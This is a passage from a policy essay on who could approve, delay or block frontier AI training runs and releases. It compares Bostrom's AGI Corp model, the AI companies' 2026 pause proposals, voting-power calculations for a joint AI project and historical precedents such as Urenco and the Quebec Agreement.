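A project without the United States would still have unequal members. Germany would contribute far more than Estonia, and somebody would have to decide whether Estonia could stop a release.

The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues leaves most governance decisions to the founders. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their access and licensing rights could grow with their contributions, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments would supervise, while appointed managers would run the project without waiting for consensus. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The *Blueprint* contains no voting rule and doesn't specify who could halt a training run. Access in proportion to contributions is fair to taxpayers, but a small member might end up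 dependent on Germany and France instead of the United States.

Urenco, a European uranium company, is an example of one way to handle this. In the late 1960s Western Europe depended largely on the United States for enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been working on centrifuges to make their own, and in March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to enrich uranium together.

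The treaty set up a Joint Committee on which each government has one representative and one vote. Every decision must be unanimous, so the Netherlands has the same veto as its much larger partners. But the committee deals with only a short list of subjects, chiefly safeguards against military use, secrecy, exports, and transfers of the technology. Urenco's managers run the plants. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and German electricity companies own the remaining third.

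West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell nuclear technology to Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Urenco was to supply the fuel. Dutch politicians used their country's veto in Urenco to press for stricter controls on the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce, and the dispute lasted until 1978. Partly in response, the German side planned its own enrichment plant at Gronau, just across the border, instead of relying on expansion at the Dutch site. The veto gave a small country real influence, but that influence was limited because West Germany already had the technology and could build at home.

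Requiring unanimous decisions didn't keep centrifuge technology secret either. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Pakistan still needed years to build the machines, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would need only the chips to run them.

Urenco's rules would suit a joint AI project's decisions about giving weights to outsiders, because those decisions can't be reversed and would be infrequent. The rules would be much harder to apply to training runs. Urenco had three governments, but a project joining the 18 EU states in the gigafactory purchases with Canada and Australia would have 20 vetoes. Urenco's governments could also tolerate arguing about Brazil for three years, whereas the *Blueprint* expects the cost of a leading training run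 to rise almost fourteenfold in that time.

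## The case for shared authority among companies and their host government

Supporters of a fifth position would leave frontier AI with the companies, which already have laboratories, and divide authority among the developers, their shareholders and the host state. Other countries would get most of their influence by buying shares. A committee of 20 governments would first need a laboratory, and it would be slow to approve a training run.

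The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) makes the fullest version of this case in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He thinks a rough form of his proposal already exists, since investors can buy shares in several AI developers and many of their suppliers, and governments can regulate them all. He therefore advises partly keeping this arrangement and, above all, not nationalising the companies.

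### AGI Corp

Bostrom's main example is AGI Corp, an imaginary publicly traded American company. Anyone in the world could buy its shares, including the governments and citizens of rival states, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The US government might help the company get well ahead by subsidising it and keeping advanced chips from its competitors. AGI Corp might also buy those competitors.

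He also describes a version with several companies, which is closer to the present situation, and doesn't choose between the two. A single developer could pause more easily, which is also MacAskill's reason for wanting one project, but power would be less concentrated with several.

The US government would keep its ordinary power to regulate. It could stop AGI Corp from selling a product, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or make foreigners sell their shares. Bostrom calls the result "a kind of dual veto", because a project would need the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a nationalised project would need only the government's.

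The government's veto is the stronger one, though. The government can take a company to court, or use the Defense Production Act to make it disclose what its technology can do and put government orders first. Bostrom lists the Act among the government's powers over defence contractors. In June 2026 Anthropic objected to the order on Fable but obeyed it. A company's veto is probably strongest before a model exists, when the government needs willing engineers to build it.

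The shareholders are supposed to provide some protection against Washington seizing AGI Corp. If rich and powerful people in many countries owned part of the company, they would lose money in a seizure, so they would lobby against it. Bostrom compares this to the way multinationals bring prominent local families into a project when they don't trust a country's courts. Rival governments might also race a little less hard if they expected to share in the profits. He concedes that this wouldn't persuade them to give up their own AI projects today.

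### What a foreign shareholder could decide

In Bostrom's example, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a set of rules for responsible AI, and class C might go to "key parties" as founder shares.

Suppose AGI Corp issued a billion A shares, 50 million B shares and one million C shares. The C shares would earn about 0.1% of the profits and have 40% of the votes. A foreign fund that bought a fifth of the A shares would earn 19% of the profits and have 8% of the votes.

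Even a shareholder with a large block of votes wouldn't decide much directly. Shareholders in an American company elect its directors and vote on mergers and changes to its charter. The directors and managers decide whether to start a training run, use a model internally or release it. Shareholders who disliked a decision could elect more cautious directors, but probably not until long after the model was in use.

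Owning shares in an AI company wouldn't guarantee access to its models. If a German pension fund had owned a tenth of Anthropic in June 2026, it would have had a claim on the profits from Fable, but its German staff still couldn't have used the model. Bostrom accepts that a host government may restrict sales abroad for military reasons, and that rivals may build their own AI because they fear such restrictions.

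Foreign governments would have other ways to influence AGI Corp. They could regulate its products at home, lobby Washington, or rely on any treaty the United States had signed. If the company had a legally defined public mission and neglected it, they could sue in an American court. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres the company had on their territory. Most of these options don't require owning shares, and middle-sized countries already have several of them.

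One of Bostrom's more original suggestions would let foreign governments jointly shut down an AI company's American data centres. Each government would use a cryptographic key to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centres down by staying silent, but five could not. This is better than an ordinary right to halt because delay favours the countries that want to stop. But Bostrom proposes it to protect investors if Washington tries to seize the company, not as a way to vote on training runs. It would also work only if the US government left it in place.

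The US government might not let the most important foreign investors buy a stake. Its Committee on Foreign Investment can block a foreign stake, or allow it but restrict the investor's votes and access to information. Bostrom suggests special waivers for countries on bad terms with the United States. But in November 2026 the government was tightening its rules on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it seems very unlikely to let Chinese investors buy a fifth of AGI Corp.

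Bostrom argues that his model would still be fairer than an American government project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, which is also extremely unequal but slightly less so.

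This comparison works better for money than for power. The lower figure measures share ownership, but Bostrom's class C shares would concentrate the votes in far fewer hands. Which foreigners benefit also depends on wealth. Norway has a large sovereign wealth fund, while most people in Nigeria have no savings to invest, and Bostrom admits that poor countries would have very little influence per person. The founders and early investors would gain most, which will annoy anyone who thinks they made the world more dangerous by starting the race. The model would still work if governments taxed some of those gains, as long as the taxes weren't confiscatory.

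Bostrom's strongest argument for the AGI Corp model is that it could start immediately. Investors and courts already understand company law, whereas MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would need a treaty and a great deal of public money. Bostrom concedes that other countries might prefer an Intelsat, because an official partnership looks more dignified than a stake in a foreign company and because AGI Corp would pay most of its taxes in the United States.

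Anthropic moved closer to the model on 19 November 2026, when it listed its shares on the stock market and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If he is right, wider ownership can make safety work harder, and Bostrom's supporters should take that seriously.

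### What the companies have promised

The developers have made their own promises. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, though Hassabis said the details needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether the four would agree on what "slow" meant.

Amodei's most concrete idea was to have outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they can look for what a company leaves out of its publications. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

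In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. METR's researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and reported in November that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. They thought help from AI was much of the reason. The finding was not especially flattering for Anthropic, which had just called for a slowdown. The assessment is good evidence that the arrangement can inform outsiders, but METR has no power to block anything.

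Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. How much authority the companies share will depend on the body's voting rule and on what happens to a member that ignores it. If two of them could stop the third from starting a training run, and the third obeyed, this would be joint authority in the full sense. Each company will still decide for itself if the body only publishes standards.

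The White House accord of 29 September involves the host government only loosely. Its six signatories promised to hire outside auditors, who may learn a good deal about a company but would apparently have no power to block a model. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also usually find a more agreeable one.

OpenAI and Microsoft have shared a much narrower decision by contract. Their original agreement let OpenAI's board declare that the company had reached AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. Under the terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run until 2032 in either case.

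That clause took a valuable decision away from the party that stood to gain from making it, and it bound both sides because either could sue. But the panel would decide only whether a model counted as AGI, and could not stop OpenAI from training or releasing it. The two companies could also rewrite the clause if both agreed, without anyone else's consent.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay on the subject combined decisions that Anthropic had already made with requests for new laws. The main decision was to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of its weights first.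 He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is usually six to 12 months at most.

Anthropic used the delay to move more people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects have continued in the meantime.

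Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable, but it may use it for safety and security research if it has confirmed that this is safe. Whether to use a model internally to build its successor is one of the hardest decisions to share. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

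Competition explains the gap between 14 days and 90. If American companies are only a few months apart, one that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. If they all waited, none would lose ground to the others, though they could still lose ground to China. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

The new law would rest on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

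1. Companies would have to assess the risks before starting to train a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. If the risk was unacceptable, the authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
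4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

This proposal would transfer much more authority than the companies have promised so far. It would cover training and internal use, which most other proposals for outside control leave out. The fourth principle is especially clever because it would let an agency that was still unsure on day 90 keep the restriction in place while it found out more. Anthropic's draft federal bill is far more cautious, since it would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge first.

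All of the new authority, however, would go to the United States. A German regulator would gain nothing under the five principles unless the US government chose to share its test results. Amodei would let American states pass stricter rules than the federal ones, so California could have more say over frontier AI than Japan.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. The paper, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, supports both continued AI development and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and the first would depend on whether they could reliably monitor what a model was doing.

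OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Companies could compare scores only if they used the same test text and divided it into pieces in the same way. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model can do with further training or tools, which are often the source of the danger. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it, and plans to publish its own progress on perplexity.

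The proposal contains no numbers and names nobody to enforce the limits. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on what they must do before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It paused without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, which is a good reason to want a common rule.

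The arrangements differ most in who could actually stop something:

| Arrangement | Who is informed | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic | METR, and the public through its reports | Anthropic |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Its members, presumably | Depends on its rules, but no government |
| White House accord | An auditor hired by each company | Each company |
| OpenAI-Microsoft clause (2025 terms) | An expert panel | The panel, but only a declaration of AGI |
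| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | The public, through Amodei's essay | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | The public, through OpenAI's perplexity results | Nobody named |
| Amodei's five principles, if enacted | US authorities and embedded evaluators, and the public after serious incidents | US authorities |

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, despite the delay. The rise does not show that shareholders will tolerate caution, because buyers may have been responding to another part of the same essay, which said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on that news.

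### Cartels and capture

Competition law complicates any agreement among the companies. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed to wait 90 days before using their best models for research, they would have a good reason, but the agreement would look a lot like a cartel. They could defend a shared safety test more easily than a shared timetable, especially if any rival could take the test on the same terms. OpenAI's thresholds fall between the two, since every company that reached one would have to stop until it had the right safeguards.

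Bostrom suggests that the US government could agree not to enforce competition law against AGI Corp. The European Union could still enforce its own competition rules. The agreement would also leave customers with less protection against a company that might be the only supplier of AGI.

A statute is a better way for companies to slow down together than an agreement among themselves, which could expose them to an antitrust lawsuit. Anthropic can already legally delay its own model, because a company acting alone isn't agreeing to anything with its rivals. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would only be obeying the law. They therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for regulation.

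David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, suspects the companies of self-interest. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so that the largest companies can keep out new ones. Sacks had also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

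Anthropic's framework of June 2026 is partly designed to avoid this problem. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Small companies would be exempt, so the early costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

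Capture could still happen less visibly. Officials would need the companies' engineers to explain the models, and might come to see the risks as the companies do. After the June cut-off, Anthropic promised to send staff to work alongside government testers. This is helpful, but it is also how this sort of influence develops. Independent evaluators would help, provided the companies didn't choose them.

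Both companies have now partly met Sacks's challenge. OpenAI paused training in September, and Anthropic put off its next model without any law requiring it. These decisions make it less likely that the September statements were a bluff, but they don't show that the rules the companies propose are right, since a company can be sincere about safety and still prefer rules that suit it.

Other critics think the companies are asking for far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote in response to Amodei, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei also wants laws, so they disagree mainly over whether anyone should build such a system at all. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier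 Essay*, thezvi similarly argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race when it competes with them, and that the standards it sets for them in return are still woefully inadequate.

The more basic weakness of these voluntary arrangements is that an agreement among laboratories doesn't bind them. If Google left the new standards body to train a model that the other two thought unsafe, they could criticise it publicly or abandon their own restraint. Abandoning restraint would punish Google but make everyone less safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues complained that no structure joins companies, evaluators and governments, and that is still largely true in late 2026.

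A law like the one Amodei wants would bind the companies, but foreigners would depend on American politics. Congress can repeal a promise not to nationalise AGI Corp or a promise to let foreigners keep their shares. The dual veto also doesn't protect other countries when a company and its host government agree on something that harms them, as they might over a profitable military contract. Those countries would still have their dividends and enough votes to fill a few board seats.

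## Do junior parties gain real influence?

A junior party can hold votes that never change a decision. Its influence depends on how many votes a proposal needs, as well as on how many it holds. Suppose three members have three, two and two votes. If a proposal needs four of the seven votes, any two members can pass it, so the member with three votes has no advantage. If it needs five, the two smaller members can't pass anything without the largest, which therefore has a veto. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) takes this example from Brams and Affuso. They also found that Luxembourg's voting power rose when Greece joined what is now the European Union in 1981, even though the existing members had tried to preserve the balance between them by keeping the same votes and the same percentage needed to pass a proposal.

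### Counting the votes that matter

Voting theorists measure this kind of power by how often a member's vote decides the result. The Banzhaf index counts how many of the combinations of members that could pass a proposal would fail without a given member. In the three-member committee that needs five votes, three combinations can pass a proposal: the largest member with either of the others, or all three together. All three combinations would fail without the largest member, and only one would fail without each smaller member. The largest member therefore has three of the five counts, or 60% of the power, and the others have 20% each.

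A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of possible orders in which that member's support is what passes the proposal, if members declare their support one at a time. Three members can do so in six orders. The largest member casts the deciding vote in four of them and each smaller member in one, which gives 67%, 17% and 17%.

In MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, the United States holds a majority of the votes, so on ordinary decisions both indices give it 100% of the power and every other member none.

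Major decisions must pass both a two-thirds vote and a head count. Suppose that only the nine founders hold votes, as they might before the project sells any shares. The United States then casts 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, which meets the two-thirds test by itself. The other founders have only 15 votes between them, so they can't meet it without the United States. The head count requires six of the nine founders to agree, so the United States needs the support of any five of the other eight to pass a major decision.

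There are 56 ways to choose five partners from eight, 28 ways to choose six, eight ways to choose seven, and one way to choose all eight. That gives 93 winning combinations, and the United States is indispensable in every one. Each of the eight other founders, such as the Netherlands, is indispensable only if the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven agree, which can happen in 35 ways. These counts total 93 + (8 × 35) = 373, so the Banzhaf index gives the United States 93/373, or 25%, and each other founder 35/373, or 9%.

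The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often each founder's agreement tips the result, across every possible order of the nine founders. The United States tips it whenever at least five others have already agreed, which means it comes sixth or later. Each place is equally likely, so its share is 4/9, or 44%. The other eight founders split the remaining 5/9 equally and get 7% each.

The indices disagree because they weight large majorities differently. All nine founders agree in only one combination, so that case counts for very little in the Banzhaf index. But the United States comes last in a ninth of all the orders, and every one of those counts toward its Shapley-Shubik score. Banzhaf suits a council whose members decide independently, each as likely to agree as to refuse, while Shapley-Shubik suits one whose members tend to lean the same way. Close allies looking at the same safety tests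 would probably lean the same way, so the Shapley-Shubik figure of 44% may be the better measure of American power.

Both calculations use MacAskill's main proposal. The draft treaty that Forethought published with it drops the head count and requires only two thirds of the "vote share". It does not specify whether unsold shares count towards the total. If only sold shares count, the United States again decides alone. If unsold shares count too, a major decision needs 66.7 votes out of 100, and the founders have only 67. Assuming that the eight junior founders hold equal stakes of just under 2%, all nine founders would have to agree, so New Zealand could block the release of a model.

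| Decision and rule, with only founders voting | United States (Banzhaf / Shapley-Shubik) | Each other founder (Banzhaf / Shapley-Shubik) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Major decisions, main proposal | 25% / 44% | 9% / 7% |
| Major decisions, draft treaty, unsold shares ignored | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Major decisions, draft treaty, unsold shares counted | 11% / 11% | 11% / 11% |

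A country could buy a large stake in the project and gain no voting power. Suppose China bought all 23% of the equity on offer, and the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes (the plan does not specify whether it would). A major decision would then need 60 of 90 votes. The United States and any five other founders would have 61, so once they had met the head count they would never need China's votes. Under the draft treaty, which has no head count, the same stake would give China 21% of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, and each junior founder's power would fall to 4%.

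### What a veto is worth in bargaining

A power index measures how likely a vote is to be decisive, but not what the voter can get in exchange for it. Economists study this bargaining by having committees divide a sum of money. Drouvelis and colleagues give a three-member committee up to 20 rounds to divide 120 points. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If the committee never agrees, everyone gets nothing.

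The theoretical result comes from working backwards from the last round, where whoever makes the proposal can take everything, so each member expects 40 points on average. One round earlier, a smaller member has to offer the veto holder 40 points to win its vote. The veto holder can offer 40 to either of the smaller members, so each of them may be left out. The veto holder's expected share therefore rises to about 53 points and the others' falls to 33. Repeating this reasoning back to the first round leaves the veto holder expecting 118 points and the others one each. The veto holder thus gets 98% of the points, although the indices gave it 60% or 67% of the power in the same committee. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) likewise found that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium.

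Real people are less ruthless, or at least less willing to accept one point. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) reports an experiment on committees with and without a veto player. Whenever a proposal failed, the money shrank by 5% in "non-urgent" committees and by 50% in "urgent" ones (Sung, *Essays on veto bargaining games*, 2007).

Urgency should make a large difference, because a veto player that needs a quick agreement has to accept a worse offer. If three selfish players, one of them with a veto, are equally likely to make each proposal and can go on bargaining indefinitely, the veto player can expect about 84% of the money when each round of delay reduces its value by 5%, but only 43% when each round reduces it by 50%.

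In the laboratory, committees with a veto player took longer to agree, and veto players' proposals won less support than other members' did. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise, and accepted smaller shares, than people in committees where nobody had one. They still held out for more than the theory predicted they would get. The veto was most valuable to a player who also made the proposal, and Sung suggests limiting veto players' right to make proposals, for instance by not letting them chair the committee.

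This is useful advice for a joint AI project. The United States would be the only founder able to veto major decisions alone. Its majority on ordinary decisions would also let it control the management, which would probably draft most proposals. The junior founders could ask for the right to put their own release conditions to a vote. The comparison is limited because the players were dividing money, and a decision to release a model is harder to divide, although members can bargain over its timing and safeguards.

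Adding members can also help weaker members. Drouvelis and colleagues tested this by adding a fourth member, with one vote, to a three-member committee. The two smaller members and the newcomer could then reach the five votes needed without the largest member, which ended its veto. In theory, this raises each smaller member's earnings from one point to about 30. In an experiment with 160 students, average earnings moved in the predicted direction. But no newcomer could end the American veto in MacAskill's project, because all the other members together would have at most 48% of the votes.

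An AI project would make many decisions, each starting from the results of the last. Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* models a committee that divides money repeatedly, with each division staying in force until the members agree on another. The member with a veto eventually gets almost everything, though more slowly if it has less control over the agenda. The paper's laboratory experiments support its main predictions. In Sethi and Verriest's *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, however, the members without a veto can protect one another if they are patient and start with large shares. Junior parties therefore have a reason to bargain hard over the opening terms.

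Another solution is to give everybody a veto. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had groups of three divide a sum that shrank after each rejected offer, under either majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, shares were more equal and everyone received something, but people rejected more offers and so lost more of the money.

### Influence outside the rules

All these calculations assume that members know what they want from a vote. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which introduced the distinction between the two kinds of authority. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project, and both she and a subordinate try to find out which projects are good. If she learns enough, she picks her own favorite. If only the subordinate does, she approves his suggestion, because their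 interests overlap enough to make his choice better than a blind guess, which could land on a disastrous project. He then has real authority over a decision that is formally hers.

Suppose a junior government with a consent right has a 20% chance of understanding a proposed release well enough to judge it, and the laboratory has a 90% chance. The government then makes the real decision 20% of the time. The laboratory makes it in 90% of the remaining cases, or 72% of the total, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to go ahead. If the government hires evaluators who raise its chance to 70%, it makes the real decision 70% of the time and the laboratory 27%, even though the voting rule hasn't changed.

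In this model, oversight also has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. In an AI laboratory, this might reduce research into safer ways to release AI models as well as work on dangerous ones.

Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, according to Forethought, so even a small member could check what the American managers told it. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group also relies on sharing information, since its members have no vote on whether to use American weapons.

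Information is less useful to a junior party if the senior party can ignore the vote. The power indices assume that nothing happens when a proposal fails. Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) examines a superpower that can act anyway. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the UN Security Council's authorisation, which Russia and China would have vetoed. Countries that expect the superpower to act alone may vote for a resolution they dislike because unilateral action would be worse.

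The same logic limits a junior party's veto. Suppose the United States wants to release a model now and the junior members want to wait 12 months. If the United States would lose as much by leaving the project as by waiting three months, it will accept a delay of up to three months and leave over anything longer. The junior members can therefore use their veto to win a delay of at most three months, even if the treaty puts no limit on it. They would gain more influence if the United States had more to lose by leaving, but not from a more complicated voting rule.

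Powerful states also rarely need to walk out. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), a study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization and the European Union, Randall Stone argues that powerful states accept rules giving weaker members a good deal of formal influence, and that weaker members in return let a powerful state take informal control when its vital interests are at stake. In early 1995, the United States pressed the IMF to approve a rescue of Mexico at very short notice. The loan of nearly $18 billion, the largest the IMF had ever made, went ahead even though several European directors abstained in protest.

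Stone's bargain works only if emergencies are rare, because weaker members will otherwise stop believing in the ordinary rules. This is a serious problem for AI because the decisions that allies most want to share, such as whether to withdraw a dangerous model, are often urgent, as in the June 2026 cut-off. In laboratory experiments, urgency weakens a veto player because it has to wait for the others, but a government that can act without waiting doesn't have this weakness.

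### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain, as the junior partner to the United States, once held an explicit right of consent over the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in showing that a bomb was feasible, and Britain responded coolly when President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. The American project soon overtook the British one, and by early 1943 American officials were withholding information. Winston Churchill had to press Roosevelt to resume the exchange.

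Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. In the text published in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the United States and Britain promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to pass information about it to third parties unless both agreed. This was a major concession by the United States, which, according to the agreement, was bearing far more of the cost.

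The rest of the agreement was less generous to Britain. Britain let the American president set the terms on which it would share in any industrial or commercial benefits after the war. Scientists working on the same research in both countries would exchange information fully, but each exchange about designing, building and running large plants needed its own arrangement. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would approve these arrangements, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian, and their governments controlled it.

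The Americans asked for Britain's consent in the summer of 1945. Churchill approved, and on 4 July, 12 days before the first test, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that the British government agreed to using the bomb against Japan. The British attached no conditions about targets or timing, and the Americans made those decisions without them.

This alone does not show that the right was worthless, because Churchill wanted to use the bomb and had no reason to refuse. He might have bargained over the details if he had cared about them. Still, it is hard to believe that Truman would have left a finished weapon unused because Britain objected, though nobody ever tested this.

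The exchange of information ended soon after the war. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to stop. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the document. In November 1945 Truman signed another promise of "full and effective" cooperation, but in 1946 he refused to help Britain build its own plants. That August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It prohibited sharing secret atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain. McMahon and most of his colleagues hadn't known about the Quebec Agreement.

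Britain formally kept its consent right, since the Act didn't mention it. Leading senators learned of it in 1947 and were appalled that a foreign government could veto the use of American weapons. They wanted it removed at a time when Britain badly needed American economic aid. The United States also wanted more uranium. The two countries bought ore jointly, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and had split it equally since 1946.

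In January 1948 Britain and the United States reached an informal settlement, the *modus vivendi*. Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have all the Congo's production for the next two years. In return the Americans promised to share information in nine technical areas, but Britain got less than it had hoped. It tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States did not change its law and resume close nuclear cooperation until 1958.

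Britain's right was fragile partly because the agreement was secret. Two leaders had signed it without asking Congress, which therefore felt no obligation to respect it and unknowingly passed a law that conflicted with it. Britain had also made its most valuable contribution early. Once its scientists had shared what they knew and the Americans had built their factories, the United States could carry on without British help. Britain had no physical control over the bombs either, so it could only protest if the Americans ignored its refusal.

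Britain got anything at all in 1948 mainly because the Americans needed new uranium deliveries every year. Allies who contribute their best researchers and a single payment to an AI project would be repeating Britain's mistake. They would do better to supply chips or chipmaking equipment in instalments, and to have their legislatures and the US Congress approve the right of consent before the first delivery.

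### When junior parties have had influence

Junior parties have had the most influence when the senior party needed something it couldn't easily replace. In 1964 the United States needed foreign ground stations for its satellites, and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. For AI, it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Forethought warns in its history of Intelsat that the United States could reduce this dependence by developing its own industry or by acquiring enough chips to build AGI. Junior parties therefore have the most leverage before it has acquired those chips.

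A scarce input gives countries more influence if they agree beforehand to use it together. In the Intelsat talks, the Americans accepted the European bloc partly because negotiating with it was quicker than dealing with the governments one by one. In MacAskill's plan, the four chip-supply founders (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are just enough to block a major decision, because without them the United States could find only four partners. If the four promised always to vote together, their combined share of voting power would rise from 38% to 44% on the Banzhaf index and from 28% to 47% on the Shapley-Shubik index, matching the United States on both.

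Much of the chip countries' gain in influence would come from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Each of the four would fall from 9% to 3% on the Banzhaf index of voting power unless they formed their own bloc, in which case the two blocs and the United States would each have a third. The chip countries would also have to vote together to keep their veto, because the United States could break it by winning over just one of them.

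Countries with few votes can sometimes get a good deal without joining a bloc. When negotiations over Intelsat's permanent rules stalled in 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and a working group used it as the basis for the final text. The United States had wanted to keep the ban on separate regional systems, but the new rules included a procedure for setting them up. Japan and Australia had more influence than any power index would have predicted because they offered a draft that others could accept when the conference needed one.

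The other condition is a short list of decisions that the senior party can't make alone, like the fourteen in Intelsat's interim rules. A short list restricts the senior party less, so it has less reason to evade the rules, and the junior members can concentrate their few experts on the decisions that matter.

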